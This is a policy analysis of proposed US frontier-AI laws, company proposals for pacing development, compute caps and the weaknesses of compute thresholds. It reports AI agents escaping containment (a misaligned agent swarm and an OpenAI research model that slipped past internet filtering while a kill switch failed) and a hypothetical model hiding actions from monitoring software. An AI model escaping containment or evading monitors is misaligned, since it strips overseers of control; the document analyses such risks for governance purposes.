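| Main test for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue and spending on AI, in two tiers |
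| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Emergency stop | None listed | Yes |
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically target the development of AI models | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Duration of that displacement | Three years | No end date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Federal funding | $100 million a year for three years | None, apart from fees |

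Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and "strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases published. Losing the whistleblower protections weakens the bill, because regulators often learn of hidden faults from employees. The lack of funding could also matter, since the Commerce Department would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days and then license and supervise the auditors.

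### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. It would have to publish a report when it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its other duties would depend on a total amount of money, counted across the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

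| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The bill's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both its spending and revenue thresholds. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties. Yet spending is a good sign of a frontier developer, because a company has to pay for computing power before it has anything to sell. California's law has the same gap.

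The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds, including the compute threshold, but not lower them. Raising them would exempt harmless models as training budgets grow. But the compute needed for a given ability has been falling, so a developer might eventually train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could then bring it under the law.

The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's. To qualify, an incident must involve help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four types require no harm. One is loss of control, which the bill doesn't define.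 Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours of learning about it.

Large developers would also have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. Like New York's disclosure filing, this requirement resembles a licence, but the bill gives officials no power to reject the statement on safety grounds. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

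### Audits, and a missing corrective order

The FRONTIER Act would make it harder than it is in California for companies to set themselves easy standards, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for their frameworks. Large developers would then pay for a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks, much as in Illinois.

Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The organization would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and it would assess internal use as well as released models. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the company could not negotiate the findings first.

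Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Wasil and colleagues instead proposed fixed limits. If a model were expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. Many people would not accept that risk on those terms, particularly as the company would collect much of the benefit and strangers would bear most of the damage. The developer would also supply most of the figures for the benefits.

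An assessor would have reason to be strict, because it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. But it would also have reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses and pays it, and victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

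When an assessor recommends a correction, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor has another seven to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The company must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary of the assessor's findings. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking these rules, but no clause clearly requires it to make the correction. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might provide the power to require corrections. But the phrase appears in a passage about licensing assessors, so a company could argue that it applies only to them.

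### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Development includes training, so this is the only proposal in this section that would clearly let the government halt a training run. A narrower order could, for instance, bar certain customers or allow use only with specified safeguards. Orders would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

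The power would cover every frontier developer, including a start-up with no revenue. But nobody would have to inspect such a start-up, so the Secretary might not learn of a danger in time. An assessor of a very large developer would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model's inadequate precautions posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill defines the phrase containing "imminent" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary act whenever a material risk exists now, even if the harm might be years away. A court might instead decide that "imminent" has to add something, since the word suggests that disaster must be close. The sponsors should settle this, because the strength of the Secretary's power depends on it.

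The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary issued the order on 1 March, the timetable could be:

- by 11 March, the company applies for a hearing
- by 10 April, the Secretary holds it and decides, with the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order
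- by 15 April, the provisional order expires, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one
- 90 days after its issue, the final order expires, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it.

Until there is a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose six weeks of business before a judge assessed the evidence. That would be a serious harm if the order were mistaken, but quick court review would also let a company delay a justified order. The hearing is a partial safeguard, although the Secretary who issued the order also decides the hearing's outcome.

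Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under this section. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, which would give companies a more predictable procedure. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have to state clearly how the two powers relate to each other.

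The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the kind of state law the preemption clause targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue over violations. A later section covers the dispute over preemption, including whether this is a fair exchange.

### What has changed since July

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted the House committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. After the Hugging Face incident, he also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The July text requires companies to secure their model weights but has no specific rule about isolating a model during tests, so the amendment would address the fault that let OpenAI's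 agents escape.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. An outline of a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, appeared the same day. Neither document shows exactly what officials could do, because that depends on the wording of the legislation. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act, for example, did not mention corrective actions, or that companies might be free to ignore them. H.R. 9925, like the AI Kill Switch Act, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

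### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

The two companies' proposals of June 2026 differ mainly over whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would give the government a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with no sales could therefore meet the financial test through its spending. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

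Developers would test their models for the four risks that Amodei lists and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and the most capable models, and publish its own review. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. That is stricter than Anthropic's arrangement with METR in October, under which the company could have vetoed publication.

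The power to block is less definite than Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification suggests. Anthropic offers it as a set of options for legislators. An agency could act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, despite the safeguards.

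The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. In the most restrained version, the agency could not rely on its own judgement of the risk and would have to ask a court for the remedy. This protects companies from a hostile or careless agency, but a lenient evaluator could leave the government with no grounds to act, so the choice of evaluator is very important. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. The framework does not clearly require a developer to wait for the evaluator's review before releasing a model, so it is closer to a corrective order than to approval. In November Amodei went further and proposed a power to block risky training runs, which the next section covers.

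OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would conduct the evaluations once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

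Khan argues that the requirement is closer to advice because the evaluator cannot withhold permission. The deadline makes this worse because permission becomes automatic if CAISI misses it, which would be most likely when several companies released models at once. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. She also recognises that OpenAI's design has a legitimate purpose, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

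A published federal warning would put some pressure on a company not to release a model. A company that released it anyway would have a harder time defending itself if sued, and the blueprint would preserve liability for severe harms. Customers such as banks and hospitals might also refuse to use the model. But these pressures are weakest for the worst outcomes, because a lawsuit cannot reverse them.

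### One model under each proposal

Suppose a company that qualifies as very large finishes a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It has not released the model, but its staff have begun to use it. In tests, an outside auditor finds that the model sometimes hides its actions from monitoring software, and the company has no reliable way to fix this. Nobody has been hurt, but the auditor considers the behavior an unresolved risk of losing control of the model.

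| Proposal | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| S.5616 | Nothing about loss of control; it could forbid release only if the model also posed an inadequately reduced weapons or hacking risk |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Test the model, demand its weights and advise Congress, but not forbid release by a developer that cooperates |
| Great American AI Act draft | Receive the audit and sue over violations |
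| FRONTIER Act, if the risk is not imminent | Receive the assessment, require another one and fine the company for failing to respond, but probably not order it to fix the fault |
| FRONTIER Act, if the risk is imminent | Suspend further training, internal use and release |
| Anthropic's framework | Seek a fine, a ban on further releases or limits on use, if the evaluator calls the catastrophic risk from current use significant |
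| OpenAI's blueprint | Recommend safeguards and require the company to publish the findings |

The AI Kill Switch Act would not yet help either, because its definition of an incident excludes behaviour in structured tests. The FRONTIER Act gives the government the most power in this example, but only if the risk counts as imminent. An assessor could reasonably hesitate to call it imminent, since doing so would trigger an emergency procedure against the client that pays its fees. A simple power to order the fault fixed before release would suit this case better than either of the bill's two outcomes and would be less disruptive than a suspension.

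The result also differs when the auditor finds weak evidence instead of a definite fault. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR judged the risk low but the evidence inadequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor could record such a finding as a deficiency and recommend better monitoring, but the Secretary would have no basis for an emergency order. Because METR did not find a significant risk, the agency in Anthropic's framework could act only if the evaluator had lacked time or access, or if one of the other violations had occurred. S.5616 comes closest to letting the government hold back a model because its developer has not done enough to show that it is safe, but only where the danger is a weapon or a cyberattack.

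## Proposals to cap or slow the training of more capable models

The bills before Congress would act on one model at a time. Other proposals would limit how capable AI models become, or how quickly, and the terms for these limits are easy to confuse. A compute threshold of 10^27 operations would impose legal duties on a developer that crosses it but let training continue, while a compute cap at the same figure would require the developer to stop there. A pause would stop all training of a certain kind for a time, however good a developer's safeguards were. Pacing would deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, with the permitted level rising either on a timetable or as safeguards improved.

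### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the many thousands who signed. No leading company paused, and Musk founded a competing AI company, xAI, the same year.

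The letter set no numerical limit that an inspector could have checked. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, and there was no agreed way to decide whether another model was "more powerful". Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also opposed the letter, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he still calls the letter a mistake.

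In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that nobody could have made good use of the six-month pause. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of the letter as a plan for research. But the letter also asked developers to spend the time helping governments to build regulation. Weak models were no obstacle to that work, but six months was too short for it. The California legislature later took slightly longer than that to pass a single bill, SB 1047.

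### Hard limits on computation

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has since proposed two numerical caps in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The total computation behind any model's output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and a system could not produce outputs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

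The first cap is about twice the training compute of the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would need more than nine months to reach it. The second cap limits the computing speed used to run a model, and it equals the example cluster's peak speed. A system that stayed within the first cap might still be dangerous if it worked extremely fast or as a vast number of connected copies.

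Aguirre wants the United States and China each to decide against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and then to agree on limits that each can verify. Enforcement would rely on secret cryptographic keys held in the chips, which let the chips' maker or another authority control some of what the chips do. The authority could limit the size of a cluster by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. It could also license a fixed amount of computation at a time, so a system would stop working if the authority withheld the next licence. Aguirre says the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version.

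He also admits that the caps would not stay effective on their own. As hardware improves, smaller clusters would reach the speed limit. Better training methods would be a more serious problem. One study found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If that held for frontier models, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 6 × 10^25 in three years, so a government would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities where they were. Aguirre expects the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but not to stop every system capable of serious harm. He would therefore add licensing, and would make developers of the most autonomous, general and capable systems liable for harm even without proof of fault.

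The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted a much stricter international agreement in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision, and people could keep using today's AI applications. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took 38 times the computation that the agreement would allow for a new training run. Unlike Aguirre's cap, which would leave some room for growth, MIRI's would return training to the scale of several years earlier.

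A cap this low is easy to break in secret, because the example cluster would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Under the draft, the coalition would therefore track AI chips and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of exactly that size would need about five years to reach the cap, so smaller, unmonitored clusters would not matter much. But 16 chips fit in two ordinary AI servers, so inspectors would have to supervise universities and small firms, which Sastry and colleagues wanted compute governance to leave alone.

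The draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban addresses better training methods, which Aguirre's caps do not. It is also the hardest part to enforce, because researchers need far less equipment than a company training a frontier model.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, takes pacing to mean controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability appear in a country or worldwide. The employees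 did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the passage does not specify what the tools would be.

Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He was convinced by the Hugging Face incident and by the fact that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. After the incident, which involved a misaligned swarm of agents, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet as a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

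Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, which a later section covers. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The Latta amendment would provide one form of that support by exempting coordinated delays from antitrust law.

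In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three strengthen ideas from the framework that Anthropic published in June. For example, risk assessments would be due each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. The last two are meant to slow development itself.

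### Limiting research or blocking models

According to Parekh (2026), in the two-part newsletter essay *AI*, Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for research to make models more capable. Or it could block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

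*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed version of the first method. Each company would log all its computing work, including its purpose and the chip-hours used. An independent auditor would check the log, and the company would publish the share of computing that went to each use. The government would then cap the share for capabilities research. In the plan's illustration, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for other research, such as safety, also rises.

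Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by one year an "intelligence explosion", a surge of progress driven by AI improving AI. Because the cap is a share of a company's computing power, capabilities research can still grow as that total grows. If the company in the illustration tripled its total computing power, 19 per cent of the new total would equal 57 per cent of the old one, and capabilities research would be almost back to its former size.

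Someone would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. An experiment that stops a model from cheating at programming tasks, for example, makes the model both safer and more useful. In supplements to the plan, Dean and Larsen propose a way to make this distinction, but concede that the basic method of logging and auditing would not work against companies determined to evade it. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

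By November Amodei preferred capability thresholds, run by a qualified agency, because they reward companies for making models safer. A company that solved its containment problem could go ahead, whereas a compute cap would restrict careful and careless developers equally. This argument could be right even if Anthropic expects to do well under such a rule.

The weakness of capability thresholds is that someone has to judge whether the safeguards match the models' capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, prefers compute caps and argues that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. After METR's October review of Anthropic, for example, an official could have defended either allowing or blocking the models. An auditor counting chip-hours makes fewer such judgements. Compute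 caps therefore look easier to enforce at present, while capability thresholds look better targeted. A legislature could combine them by setting a compute cap on research for everyone and letting the agency raise it for developers that had shown better safeguards.

### A power to block a training run

Amodei's principle on testing would let the government block a model's release, internal use or training if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials halt training, but only if a catastrophic risk was imminent. Parekh calls this power, combined with capability thresholds, close to a licence to train.

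The agency's power is closer to a veto, since the developer could apparently begin unless the agency objected. The two principles also seem to place the burden of proof differently. One requires the agency to find an unacceptable risk, while the other requires the developer's safeguards to match its model's capabilities. A bill would have to specify which rule applies.

Timing is another difficulty. Before a training run starts, the agency would have to rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities. If it waited for tests during training, the company would already have spent much of the training budget and would hold weights that a thief could steal.

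### The waiting period

The speed limit is the most specific of the five principles. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent each model from building its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and the wait would give people time to examine a model before it contributes to the next one.

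Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and better protect the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). No incident caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

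Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, these delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of one pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

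These medians are highly uncertain, but the ranking is plausible. A wait recurs with every new model, while a training run is postponed only once and other research continues in the meantime. Waits also have a limited effect, because staff can keep using the previous model for research. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

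### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

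Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure for limiting models earlier in November, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a floor. One clear advantage over a compute cap is that the limit still applies if a more efficient training method lets a company's model reach the floor with less computation.

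Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. These are strong objections. Much of a modern model's skill at long tasks comes from practice on graded problems, which need not make it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity floor could therefore keep improving its agents through reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues worried most about that kind of training, so the limit might make AI development more dangerous.

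OpenAI's essay also does not say how its proposal would be enforced. Parekh points out that it includes no role for government and no waiting period. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, says the proposal amounts to no limits at all (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). That judgment would be too harsh if the companies reached an agreement with specific numbers, but they have not done so yet.

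### What OpenAI's pause involved

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a small, voluntary version of the method that Amodei prefers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

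In its second and broader stop, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It did so after an internal research model got out of its restricted training environment on 20 September, after finding a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. The company's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

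The episode suggests that a single company could pause briefly. OpenAI itself decided which work to halt, and restarted after 11 days. At the chip price assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for that long would cost about $66 million, which a frontier developer can afford. An industry-wide pause would be much harder, because companies would need a common definition of the forbidden work and some assurance that their rivals had stopped too.

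The failed kill switch shows a weakness in any law that relies on one, because a government's order to halt training does nothing if the company's mechanism doesn't work. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has since arranged for training jobs to stop automatically, without waiting for an order, when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

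### Too weak, or harmful

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's September essay proposed slowing to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the proposed speed from 50 to 85. If six more generations of models separate Anthropic from a system it cannot stop, a 14-day wait after each would add 84 days, or less if other progress continues during the waits. By the same arithmetic, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months.

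Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise in which one company would stop its capabilities research on terms it set itself and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume if nobody followed, which would limit its loss of competitive position. The company would still have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and Irving acknowledges that companies seldom act on such evidence.

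Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's broader strategy of leading by example. Anthropic hopes that competitors will copy its safety practices, but this requires it to stay near the front, which speeds up the race. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and if they are, spreading them does too little good to justify a faster race.

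The opposite complaint is that slowing down would do harm. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that rapid progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum. In wolajacy's view, a pause would frighten investors and probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding, and the field might never recover. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent stop is unlikely because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. Investors did not panic over Anthropic's announcement. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, Parekh notes, though six weeks is a poor test of how investors would react to a long pause.

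Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would probably be a mistake, because development might resume later under worse conditions. He finds pacing more promising but says nobody knows what it means in practice. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, perhaps after a frightening incident, and to pick a flawed mechanism if no better one is ready. That is a good reason to work out the details now, even for people who hope never to use them. Rao (2026), who wants AI to advance quickly, also supports pacing, arguing in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that smoother development is faster in the end. Others suspect the large companies of regulatory capture, a charge discussed below with the political obstacles.

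### What the extra time would be for

Amodei's question about the 2023 letter also applies to his own plan, and his answer is alignment research. He describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has accordingly moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and more than 100 others are now following.

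Lifland thinks it will take many years to make very capable AI safe. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Larsen and Dean would likewise use the year gained from their cap to put a more durable policy in place. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and these critics is therefore about how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows.

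*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from progress in safety and from the ability to evaluate risk. A delay provides only the restraint, so developers and governments still have to use the added time to make safety progress and improve risk evaluations.

How a company uses its computing power may matter more than the delay, according to an economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan divides a company's compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and asks where extra compute for safety should come from. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers it to 51 per cent in the model. If the chance is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Both results are within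 one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research.

Gan chose the starting probabilities, so the figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also limits how long any capability can be delayed, which excludes a pause of many years. It assumes that more computing power reliably produces more knowledge about safety. If progress on safety depends mainly on researchers having time to understand their findings, a delay would be worth more than the model implies.

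## Why training compute is an imperfect measure of danger

Compute thresholds and compute caps both assume that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model poses more risk. This is a reasonable generalisation, but a law applies to particular models, and many are exceptions. A developer can often get the same ability from less training compute. The danger also depends on what the model has learned and who can use it. A model trained on traffic video using 10^26 operations would be less useful to a terrorist than one trained on scientific papers using a tenth as many.

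The AI researcher Sara Hooker, then at the company Cohere, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, so a law with a fixed threshold would soon cover the wrong models. One example was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year with only 8 billion. By the 6ND formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama took about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as many. Both are well below the thresholds now in force, so no law missed a dangerous model here, but larger models can also be outperformed by models trained with less compute.

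### Better training methods

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with fewer operations, for instance by filtering out poor training text or arranging the network differently. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes this many years:

t = ln 10 / ln r

With r = 3, t is about 2.1. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a developer could then reproduce it while staying well below the American thresholds. At the chip price assumed earlier, the cost of the computation would fall from about $172 million to $17 million, even if chips became no cheaper.

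A threefold efficiency gain each year is close to the standard estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. A later Epoch AI study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combined scores on many tests and found a faster rate. The rate may have risen since, if Amodei is right that AI now speeds up AI research.

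Small developers may not benefit as much as these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the improvements in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the estimated gain. Much of the rest came from methods that save more computing power in larger training runs, and so help laboratories with huge clusters more than start-ups. The most important of these was the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

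Prices for users are falling much faster than the computing power needed for training, and people easily confuse the two. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If training requirements fell that fast, they would drop from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in less than 11 months. But prices also depend on chips, competition and how efficiently a company serves its customers. A company can even lower its prices by training a smaller model for longer. If it halves a model's parameters and quadruples the training data, the 6ND formula gives twice the training compute, but each token of an answer takes half as much computation.

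### Later training and longer answers

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts graded tasks, further weakens the link between compute and ability. Much of the compute goes into failed attempts, but the training can greatly improve a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore have very different abilities, depending on how their developers divided it between training on text and training on graded tasks.

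Ordinary fine-tuning has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, compared three families of fine-tuned models with the originals. In each case, fine-tuning had added less than 10 per cent to the original training compute. One family, Minerva, was fine-tuned on mathematics. Fine-tuning can improve narrow skills considerably but usually changes general ability little.

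Developers and users can also use more computation when the model answers (inference compute). The model might reason at length before replying, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 5 per cent of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent, and the attacker can identify a successful attempt by running it. Someone who wants to make a biological virus cannot check each attempt so quickly, so repetition helps much less.

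According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a model can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more than the most efficient amount of compute on each answer. In mathematics and programming, the possible saving in training compute reaches 1,000 to 10,000 times, but each answer then takes 100,000 to a million times as much compute. These figures are rough because the underlying experiments had other purposes. If an answer normally costs one cent, a 100- to 1,000-fold increase would raise that to between $1 and $10. A company that handles a million requests a day could not afford this, but an attacker with 50 important questions easily could.

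### Learning from a larger model

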